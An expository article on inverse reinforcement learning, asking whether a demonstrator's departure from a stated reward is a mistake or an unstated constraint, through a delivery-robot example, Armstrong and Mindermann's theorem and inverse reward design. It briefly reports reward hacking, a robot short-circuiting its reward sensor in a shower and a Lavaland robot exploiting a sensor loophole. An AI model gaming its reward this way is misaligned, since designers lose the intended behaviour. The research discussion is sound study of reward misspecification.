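# Telling a demonstrator's mistakes from constraints the demonstrator never stated

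## When does a demonstration depart from the reward, and why?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and artificial intelligence in which a machine, the learner, works out how to do a task by watching a demonstrator, usually a person but sometimes another machine. Often the learner also has a reward function, a written rule that scores behaviour with numbers, and the demonstration does not always agree with it. For example, a courier might walk around a building instead of cutting through it, or a driver might leave the motorway an exit early and lose three minutes. Both score lower than they could have. They may have made a mistake, which a learner that copies them would repeat. But they may have been following a rule that the reward function leaves out, and a learner that "corrects" their behaviour would then break that rule.

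### Reward, return and regret

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise, such as positions on a floor plan), a set of actions available in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. The reward function assigns a number to each state or step. A policy specifies how likely each action is in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along it is its return. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them, which makes little difference on short routes.

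Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to the far side of a room. It can cross the room or go around it by the corridor. Its reward function penalizes time spent, so crossing has a return of −4 and going around has a return of −6. The robot records a porter making the same delivery, and the porter goes around.

The porter's regret is the best return available minus the return the porter got, which is −4 − (−6) = 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines the same difference for any policy and calls it the "suboptimality gap". The gap is zero exactly when no other policy has a higher return. A departure is demonstrated behaviour whose regret is above zero under the reward the learner was given.

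That last condition matters because the learner can do the calculation only with the stated reward, the function it was given. The true reward is what the people who set the task want, including whatever they failed to write down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate the gap with Alice, an engineer who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt. Her function rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that maximises her function as written may drive straight into it. A robot that took a longer route around the lava would have some regret under Alice's function but none under the true reward. They conclude that a learner should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it.

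### The noisy-choice model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of IRL to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and its modern form to Ng and Russell in 2000. They also point out a long-standing problem with IRL, which is that infinitely many rewards can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

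In its original form IRL asks for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is the best possible. Take that literally and mistakes disappear from the picture. The porter went around, so going around must have been best, so the stated reward must be wrong. People plainly do slip, and, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts, the field soon moved to a demonstrator who chooses well but noisily. The probability of a route is then proportional to an exponential of its return:

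P(route) = exp(β × return of the route) ÷ the sum of exp(β × return) over all possible routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this form for whole routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, while modelling taxi drivers. They required the model's routes to match the observed ones on average in certain features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions meet that requirement. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further preference among routes, and this choice gives the exponential form. The rationality parameter β, which Scobee and Sastry write explicitly, sets how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. Every route is equally likely at β = 0, and the probability concentrates on the best route as β grows.

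If the stated reward is complete and there are only two routes, the formula gives the porter a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2β)) of going around, which is 27% at β = 0.5, 12% at β = 1 and about 2% at β = 2. If the detour reduced the reward by ten points instead of two, the probability at β = 1 would be roughly one in 22,000. The model therefore predicts that small errors are common and large ones very rare. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) likewise describes choices under this model as close to random when two actions are almost equally good and almost always right when one is much better.

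A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Zheng, Takayasu and Takayasu (2025), in *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice "Rationality" Across Different Contexts*, deal with this by putting all route features on a common scale from 0 to 1. They estimate β at 1.658 from the phone locations of about 125,000 rail commuters around Tokyo. At that value, if two routes differ by one unit of cost on the common scale, commuters should take the better one 84% of the time.

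The formula does not require the other 16% to be the result of carelessness. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) suppose that drivers choose perfectly but the observer cannot see everything they care about. If the unseen part of each option's reward follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. The noise then comes from the observer's missing information, and the drivers have made no errors. Zheng and colleagues also allow for this, since their β weighs observed costs against "unmeasured preferences or habits".

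The formula also fits persistent mistakes poorly. For any β of zero or more, it never makes the worse of two routes the more likely choice, so it doesn't naturally account for someone who takes the worse route every day because of a settled false belief. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms nevertheless assume that the demonstrator is optimal, or noisy in this or a closely related way. Partly for such reasons, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of how people with limited time and attention decide.

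### What lies behind a departure

Departures from a simple reward are common. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and compared their trips with the fastest route by road speed. Only 43% of the trips matched that route for at least 90% of the distance. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that predicted travel time alone reproduced the driver's exact route on 39% of trips worldwide, and that a reward fitted to drivers' behaviour by IRL raised this to 50%. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites earlier studies in which 40% to 60% of travellers took the fastest route. Some mismatches are not strictly departures, because a route that differs by one side street may take just as long, but that hardly accounts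 for half of all trips.

The simplest cause is a slip, a random mistake that varies from one occasion to the next. A driver talking to a passenger misses a turn that she takes correctly on other days. The noisy-choice model was designed for this kind of error.

A systematic mistake recurs under the same conditions because it comes from a false belief or a flaw in planning. Kim, Kang and Sohn describe a possible case. Two drivers made the same trip at eleven in the morning. The fastest route would have taken 11.5 minutes, but the first driver chose one that took 13.6 and the second chose one that took 12.6. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate how long each driver thinks each stretch of road takes, and much of the explanation was a motorway on-ramp where queues often form. By the network's estimate, the first driver expected the fastest route to take 25.9 minutes and the chosen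 one 17.7. If that is right, the driver overestimates the delay at the ramp and will keep avoiding it. However, the method assumes that drivers take whichever route seems quickest to them, so it can't distinguish this driver from one who knew the true delay but hated merging.

A model needs separate terms for slips and systematic mistakes, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) has both. It represents each demonstrator's systematic mistakes as errors in how much weight they put on each feature of the task, and their slips as randomness in their choices, controlled by β.

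An unstated constraint is a rule or strong preference that the demonstrator follows but the stated reward omits. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general-purpose driving model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, a driver whose only stated aim is to save time will still stay under the limit, which looks needlessly slow under the stated reward.

Sometimes a demonstration only seems to depart from the reward because the learner has the wrong facts. Suppose a driver hears on the radio that a bridge is closed and takes the next one. This doesn't depart from the reward, since the first bridge wasn't available that morning, but a learner using last month's traffic data would mistake the route for a needless detour.

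Finally, the demonstrator may be unable to do better. The car in Scobee and Sastry's example may have an engine too weak for the acceleration the model permits. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, study people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The operator has to switch modes to control different axes, so the arm moves in slow, separate segments even though the operator knows where it should go. The robot can move all its joints at once, so a limit of this kind need not apply to the learner.

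A departure from the reward does not always fall under a single cause. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper, fuller packet on the same shelf. Her choice could be called a mistake, but they treat it as a limit on her options, since she never considered the second packet. In either case, a robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

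Several causes can also operate at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for language models whose choices differed from the preferences researchers intended. Allowing for both unintended preferences and flawed decision-making predicted new choices better than allowing for either alone.

Some tasks don't require separating the causes of a departure. The traffic simulations in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) multiply each road's expected travel time by a random factor, between 1 and 5 in the main runs, that represents drivers' preferences, their incomplete knowledge of the roads and their irrational behaviour all at once. This may be good enough for forecasting congestion. But a learner deciding whether to take the detour itself needs to know why the driver took it, and it cannot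 infer that from behaviour without assuming something about the demonstrator.

### Two errors with different prices

When a demonstration departs from the stated reward, the learner can defer to the demonstration by keeping the demonstrated behaviour, or override it by following the reward. Deferring is an error if the demonstrator made a mistake, and overriding is an error if the demonstrator was respecting a constraint that also applies to the learner.

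In the delivery example, suppose the room may be off limits, and that crossing it would then cost a further 52 points which the stated reward does not mention. The true returns are:

| | Room is open | Room is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the room | −4 | −56 |
| Go around | −6 | −6 |

A robot that copies the porter's detour loses 2 points per delivery if the room is open. If the room is off limits, a robot that overrides the porter and goes through the room ends up 50 points worse off than if it had taken the detour. Before the porter sets out, the robot's prior probability that the room is off limits is 5%.

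The 50 is an assumption, but there is a reason to expect this kind of imbalance. When the stated reward is right and the demonstrator is wrong, a learner that copies the demonstrator loses exactly the demonstrator's regret, which it can calculate in advance. When the demonstrator is right, the loss from overriding the demonstrator depends on something the stated reward leaves out, so the stated reward can't bound that loss.

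Deferring to the demonstrator can also be the worse error, because an unstated preference may be mild and a small waste adds up when a robot repeats it all day. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a robot arm that imitated its joystick operator needed 100 seconds to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Their method, which rewarded progress towards the goal regardless of how the operator had moved the arm, cut this to 12 seconds, so deferring to the operator would have wasted 88 seconds on every object.

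It also matters who wrote the reward. One person can supply both the statement and the behaviour and still contradict herself. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. In the delivery robot example, there may well be two people, such as a building manager who wrote the reward and a porter who demonstrated the delivery. The porter may know of a rule that the manager forgot to include. Or the porter may be avoiding a colleague who works in that room, while the manager, whose parcel it is, would not mind the robot going straight through.

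## Can behaviour alone show whether a departure is a mistake?

The robot has seen the porter go around the room once. Watching her for longer would not show whether the detour is a mistake, even if the robot learned to predict what she will do on every delivery, in every part of the building. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this claim in two lines.

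### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. If the demonstrator follows the policy π, then a pair (p, R) is compatible with that policy when

p(R) = π

Someone with that planner and that reward would do exactly what the demonstrator does. The learner in this model already has the demonstrator's full policy, π, and a description of how the environment works, so a lack of data can't explain a failure to find the right pair.

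Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. The observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce π from some reward remains possible.

A planner that ignores its reward is an odd model of a porter, but the detour fits other explanations as well. Here are three, with the returns from the delivery example:

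| Porter | True return for crossing | True return for going around | How she chooses | Best route for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a real rule | −56 | −6 | Takes the route with the higher return | Go around |
| Wrongly believes there is a rule | −4 | −6 | Subtracts 52 from any route through the room, then takes the best | Cross |
| Contrary | 56 | 6 | Takes the route with the lower return | Cross |

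The mistaken porter is the one to worry about in practice. Perhaps the room was off limits last year and nobody told her that it has reopened. She plans as if the rule were still in force, so she makes every delivery just as the rule-following porter would. The contrary porter is an absurd case. Her reward is the rule-follower's with the signs reversed, and she always picks the worst option by that reward. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is also the same on every delivery. Even a robot that knows the policy perfectly can't tell which of the three explanations is true, and which way it should go depends on the answer.

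The same problem appears if the robot reasons with probabilities. To update its belief about the reward, it needs to know how probable the observed policy is under each reward, and that is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The left-hand side cannot be calculated without P(p), a prior belief about how the porter decides. In the delivery example, the robot starts with a 5% belief that the room is off limits, and the same detour changes that belief by different amounts depending on what the robot assumes about the porter. If it assumes that she never errs, the belief rises to 100%. If it assumes the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the detour has a probability of 12% when the room is open and almost 100% when it is off limits. The ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is about 8.4, which raises the belief to 31%. If the robot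 assumes that she thinks the room is off limits whether or not it is, the detour is equally probable either way and the belief stays at 5%. If it assumes that she always takes the worse route, the belief drops to zero, because she would have gone through the room if it were off limits.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be. Here, the behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the reward to the "ought".

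### What a wrong guess can cost

In the general case, no policy does tolerably well under all the candidate rewards, so a robot that can't identify the reward can't fall back on one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a closely related problem, in which the reward reaches the machine only through a channel that may distort it. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. If any distortion is possible, the robot can't tell from its readings whether the shower reading is false, or whether the shower really is that good and the readings for baking cakes are false.

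The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the mirror world the true reward of each state is 1 minus its original value. The distortion is also changed so that the readings stay the same, and the machine therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. Let M and m be the best and worst totals that any policy could get in the original world, and let G be the machine's own total there. Its regret in the original world is M − G. In the mirror world the best total is t − m and the machine gets t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest shows that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of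 the worst policy available.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound by treating human behaviour as a distorted signal of the best behaviour. In the example of the three porters, crossing loses 50 points if the room is off limits, and going around loses 50 points if the contrary porter's reward is the true one. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between them loses 25 points on average in either case, and no other policy has a better worst case.

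This is a bound on the worst case over every conceivable reward, and it doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. If the robot drops the contrary porter from its list, it can never lose more than 2 points by going around. Dropping that porter is clearly sensible, but the reason for doing so is that someone assumed in advance that porters are not contrary, rather than anything the porter did.

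### Why more environments do not help

The long-standing ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, that many rewards fit the same policy, looks similar but is much less serious. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two parts. The first is representational. Adding a constant to every state's reward or changing the units never changes what is best to do, so the scores (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. No experiment can tell such rewards apart, and none can rule out the all-zero reward. The second part is experimental, because two rewards with different incentives may make the same behaviour optimal in the one environment where the learner has watched.

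Experiments can remove that second part. Suppose the robot knows that the porter always takes the best route and wants to find the penalty for entering the room. Her detour shows that the penalty is at least 2 points. If the corridor is lengthened until going around loses her 20 points and she still does it, the penalty is at least 16. If going around would lose her 60 points and she crosses the room instead, the penalty is at most 56. The true penalty is 52, and testing more corridor lengths would narrow the range. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose any environment can recover the reward, apart from its representation, with a small (logarithmic) number of experiments.

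*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar result for a demonstrator who is noisy in a known way. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, however precisely the learner knows the policy. The learner can determine the reward up to a constant by also watching the same demonstrator with a different discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked necessary and sufficient condition for this to work, based on the rank of a matrix.

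All of these results assume that the learner knows the planner. The corridor experiments measure how large a penalty governs the porter's choices, but they can't show whether the penalty belongs in the true reward, because a porter who wrongly believes in the rule will switch routes at exactly the same corridor length as one who is right about it. More experiments can rule out particular mistakes. For example, a porter who merely thinks that crossing takes twice as long as it does would give up the detour much sooner. But no experiment of this kind can rule out a false belief that matches the rule exactly.

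Recent work has weakened the assumption of a perfect demonstrator but not removed it. Kim and colleagues allow several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on their regret. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can shrink towards the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes near that policy. However, the limits come from outside the data. The porter's detour loses 2 points under the stated reward, so the robot must reject that reward if the declared limit is 1 point but can keep it if the limit is 3. The recovery guarantees hold only if the declared limits don't exclude the true reward, and the robot can't confirm that from the porter's routes.

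### Does the simplest explanation win?

The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is an argument that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, fails to rule out the contrary porter. Scientists usually rely on the razor to narrow down the endless rival theories that fit the same data, and most people would likewise dismiss the porter as needlessly complicated.

They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, so called because they fit the behaviour perfectly and explain nothing:

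- An indifferent planner outputs π for any reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This porter wants nothing and walks her routes by rote.
- A greedy planner takes whichever action scores highest at the current step, and the reward gives 1 point for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other. This porter wants, at every moment, to do just what she is doing.
- An anti-greedy planner takes whichever action scores lowest, and the reward gives −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other. This porter hates every step she takes and takes it for that reason.

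A robot that adopted one of these rewards would be useless or worse. The zero reward would let it do anything. With the greedy porter's reward, it would always copy her and never find a mistake, and with the anti-greedy porter's reward, it would avoid whatever she does.

Yet all three pairs are very simple relative to the alternatives. Any compatible pair, including a sensible one, produces π when its planner is run on its reward. The shortest program for that pair therefore needs only a few more instructions to build any of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the reward and output π" or "give 1 point for following π". Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if conversions of this sort, including a reversal of both signs, never lengthen the shortest program by more than c. By their Proposition 7, the shortest program for each degenerate pair in such a language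 is at most c longer than the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair.

Proposition 8 concerns the contrary porter. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), where the planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c, because reversing the signs adds at most c to the complexity and reversing them again restores the original pair.

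A difference of a few bits can matter, because under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. An explanation that needs three more bits is eight times less probable, so simplicity might favour the ordinary porter over the contrary one. But this is a poor basis for deciding what a porter wants, because whether "take the lowest" needs more symbols than "take the highest" depends on the programming language, and a language built around minimising costs would reverse the advantage.

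The sensible pair is the one that people would recognise as a fair account of the porter's aims and errors. Neither proposition rules out that this pair is the simplest of all, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is not the simplest, but they present this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and support it with informal arguments.

One reason is that a sensible pair has to contain much detail about human error. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring bias. A full account would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since the regret they imply is the same at every step. They also argue that a sensible pair depends on choices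 that the behaviour doesn't settle. American and Indian observers explained the same actions differently, and participants in a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour, without success.

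Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the conjecture in October 2019 in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, a forum post listed on LessWrong. He argued that these arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, as they need to. Human behaviour is also complex, and since wants and biases produced it, the shortest program for it may well include them. In that case the degenerate pairs, which have to build on that program, would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

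One reasonable reply is that a sensible pair yields the porter's errors as well as her behaviour, so its program must be longer than the shortest one that generates her behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to compute the errors from the behaviour. But the two sides disagree about whether such a way exists, and the failure to find one so far is only moderate evidence that it doesn't. Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture is open. This doesn't rescue Occam's razor, though, because Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all, its mirror image is at most c longer.

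Kokotajlo also argues that the reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. One could construct degenerate versions of that too, for example by writing the whole history of the universe into the laws, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another forum post, points to a difference. If two versions of general relativity always make identical predictions, it doesn't matter which one a physicist uses to make them. With preferences it does matter, because the robot will act on the reward it infers for the porter, and pairs that predict the same behaviour from the porter can send the robot in opposite directions. The contrast isn't absolute, since physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right division between laws and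 starting conditions. But it does explain why accurate prediction isn't enough here.

### Other ways out

The length of a program depends on the language, so one could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every rival takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that simplicity would then pick the right answer. But whoever designs such a language must already know the answer, and the language isn't c-reasonable for any modest c, because reversing two signs in it would take millions of symbols. No definition of a reasonable language is agreed on, so the result is less precise than a theorem about a particular language would be. Still, the conversions the result relies on take a line or two in ordinary programming languages.

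A more interesting objection is that the measure of complexity should count running time as well as program length. The greedy porter's program is short but slow, because it has to run π again for every available action to find the one that scores 1 point. Counting time might penalise this enough to eliminate the pair, but it would not eliminate the indifferent porter, whose program runs π only once. For the other two degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest letting the planner read the reward function's source code. The planner can then check whether that code is merely a wrapper around a policy and, if so, run the policy directly. They only sketch the proof, and not everyone will accept a planner that reads code. But the objection fails even without this step, because it has to eliminate all the bad pairs and the indifferent porter remains.

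Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, since each has one trivial half, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the pairs can be mixed. Suppose the porter wants nothing on the ground floor and walks by rote there, while upstairs she wants to do exactly what she does. Moving the dividing line shifts complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. They don't prove that such hybrids are simpler than the sensible pair, only that there is no reason to expect otherwise, and this is probably the weakest of their replies. The requirement also fails to exclude the contrary porter, because reversing the signs of both planner and reward doesn't change their relative complexity.

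The most promising solution is to look at how the demonstrator decides instead of relying on behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and the hand ends. She may want to win money, or she may want to seduce Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but calling fits both. The difference is in her reasoning, since she has either calculated from the cards that she will probably win the money or judged from Bob's manner that she will probably lose it to him.

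Now suppose that Alice is a program that the observer can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer can easily tell the two versions apart, although they make the same move.

This provides information that behaviour can't, but it depends on labels. The reader has to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. A program with meaningless variable names would be harder to interpret, and brains have no variable names. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in real life we would find out what Alice wants by watching her in other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. They add that interpreting what we saw would already require assuming a great deal about people.

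### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. A normative assumption is a claim about the reward, the planner or both that observation alone can't establish and that favours some compatible pairs over others. The word "normative" describes the assumption's content, which concerns what counts as a good outcome for the person or what counts as deciding well.

Much of the work on learning from demonstration already relies on assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward. Examples include the noisy-choice model, which assumes that people tend towards what they want, the declared limits on regret in Kim and colleagues' method, and any model of a specific human bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner from data with a neural network. It finds that training the planner and the reward together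 from scratch cannot work, because maximising a reward produces the same behaviour as minimising its negative. It therefore starts from a planner that maximises reward, or first trains the planner on tasks where the reward is known. Everitt and colleagues likewise get all their positive results by assuming that distortion is limited. They assume that the designers have made certain states safe and that only a limited number of the others can give false readings.

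In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong returned to the question of how much must be assumed. On an optimistic view, a few assumptions are enough, and he rejected the reading that nobody can ever know what anyone wants. A programmer supplies a few labels, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". These give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then use everything that people have written about their wants and failings, from psychology papers to novels. Without those labels, such writing is just more behaviour to explain, and one of the simplest explanations is that people are perfectly rational and make these statements for effect.

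On the pessimistic view, a few labels don't generalise. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally much closer to a taste, such as a liking for chocolate, than to hindsight bias or racial bias. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble each other, a machine that has learned from a handful of examples will misclassify cases as soon as it moves beyond them. More computing power wouldn't fix this, because the categories would be badly separated. Armstrong's post contains no decisive evidence for either view, and the answer may differ by task, since a porter's reasons for avoiding a room are presumably easier to classify than a voter's reasons for choosing a party.

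People do tell mistakes from unstated constraints every day. Suppose two supervisors watch the porter take the corridor, and each concludes separately that she has forgotten that the room reopened. The theorem applies to them as much as to the robot. What they saw fits a real rule, a contrary porter or a porter who wants nothing equally well, so it can't explain why they agree. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right about Occam's razor, a shared preference for simplicity can't fully explain it either. The supervisors must also have brought assumptions about porters, such as that they generally want to finish their rounds and sometimes miss announcements. Armstrong suggests that people get many such assumptions from empathy, by projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto the person they are watching. That would explain why the judgement feels effortless, and why observers from different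 cultures, who bring different assumptions, can watch the same act and disagree about whether it was a mistake.

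## How much does the stated reward tell the learner?

The robot has evidence from its stated reward as well as from the porter's route. The building manager wrote a reward that scores time and doesn't mention the room. That omission is some evidence that crossing the room is fine, but only if he was thinking of the room when he wrote the reward. He may have forgotten it or never known of it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a method called inverse reward design (IRD) on this difference. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, judged by the designer's true reward, in the settings they have in mind. The stated reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those settings but poor evidence about other settings. Given the stated reward and a description of the training environment, which represents the settings the designer had in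 mind, IRD infers how probable each candidate true reward is.

### From a written reward to a belief

The formula has the same shape as the noisy-choice model, except that a designer now chooses among reward functions instead of a porter choosing among routes:

P(stated reward | true reward) = exp(β × V) ÷ Z

Here V is the true return, on average, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

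P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Z depends on the true reward, so the learner can't drop it. Adding 100 points to every route under a candidate true reward multiplies exp(β × V) by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Without Z, the learner would favor the more generous reward for no good reason. With Z, the increase cancels because every alternative the designer might have written gains the same 100 points.

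In the delivery example, suppose the manager had only two rewards to choose from. One scores time alone. The other also penalizes entering the room heavily enough that the robot takes the corridor instead. He chose the time-only reward, and his β is 0.1.

Suppose first that he tested it on a floor plan that included the room. The time-only reward makes the robot cross, for a true return of −4 if the room is open and −56 if it is off limits. The room-penalty reward makes the robot go around, for −6 in either case. So the probability that he writes the time-only reward is

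- 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, if the room is open
- 1 ÷ (1 + exp(5)), or 0.67%, if it is off limits

The likelihood ratio is about 82 to 1 against a ban, so the robot's belief that the room is off limits falls from 5% to about 0.06%. Almost all of this drop comes from the second probability, because the manager would choose the wrong reward only about once in 150 attempts if the room were barred. If the room is open, he is nearly indifferent between the two rewards, since a poor choice loses only 2 points.

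Now suppose his floor plan showed the corridor but not the room. Both rewards send the robot along the corridor, so he is equally likely to write either one whether or not the room is off limits. The ratio is 1, so the belief stays at 5%.

This difference also affects what the robot concludes from the porter's detour. With her β at 1, the detour raised a belief of 5% to 31%, but it raises a belief of 0.06% only to about 0.5%. The porter and the route are the same in both cases, so the resulting beliefs differ by a factor of nearly sixty entirely because of what was on the manager's floor plan.

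Usually nobody records what the designer had in mind, so the robot has to guess at that too. If it is only 90% sure that the manager tested with the room, the ratio drops from 82 to less than 10, and its belief in a ban is 0.5% instead of 0.06%. At 50%, the ratio is about 2 and the belief is 2.5%. A manager who forgot the room is much more likely to leave out a real ban than one who considered it, so even a small chance that he forgot limits how strongly the omission counts as evidence against a ban.

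The ratio also depends on β. If the manager's β were 1, like the porter's, the ratio would exceed 10²¹ to 1, which would place too much trust in any building manager. A designer's β has to be low on this scale for a 50-point oversight to remain believable.

IRD also evaluates a stated reward only by the behaviour it produces in the training environment, so two rewards that produce the same behaviour there count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. If the manager's floor plan has no rooms but he adds a penalty for entering them, the robot learns nothing from the penalty because it changes no route on that plan. A human reader would conclude that he had rooms in mind and probably wanted robots kept out of them.

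### Why the constant is hard to compute

Z is a sum of two terms when there are only two possible rewards, but realistic rewards can give each of many features any real-number weight, so Z becomes an integral over infinitely many rewards. Evaluating the integrand for even one reward requires solving a planning problem to find what a robot would do under that reward. Statisticians call a probability of this kind doubly intractable.

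Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums over a finite sample of rewards the designer might have written. They find that including the candidate true reward in the sum helps.

The other method replaces the integral over rewards with an integral over routes, raised to the power β. This turns IRD into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on imaginary data. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the stated reward, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations. The more the robot trusts the designer, the higher β is.

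At β = 0.1, the delivery robot updates as if it had seen a tenth of a demonstration of someone crossing the room. This gives a likelihood ratio of 147 to 1 instead of 82 to 1, and a belief of 0.04% instead of 0.06%. The approximation is close enough here, though it makes the manager's omission look more informative than it was.

### Lavaland

They tested IRD in 2017 on a small grid called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. As in Alice's case, the true reward penalised lava, but the stated reward had to work only on the training maps. The score was the fraction of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

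Two versions gave the robot ready-made features. In one, the features were indicators for each terrain, including lava. The weight on the lava indicator could not affect behaviour in training, so IRD left it uncertain. The other version tested reward hacking, in which a machine scores well by exploiting a loophole. Two sensors classified every training square the same way, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that took the stated reward literally could therefore head for the lava. Training gave no grounds for trusting one sensor over the other. The IRD robot took this uncertainty into account and went to a square that both sensors classified as the target.

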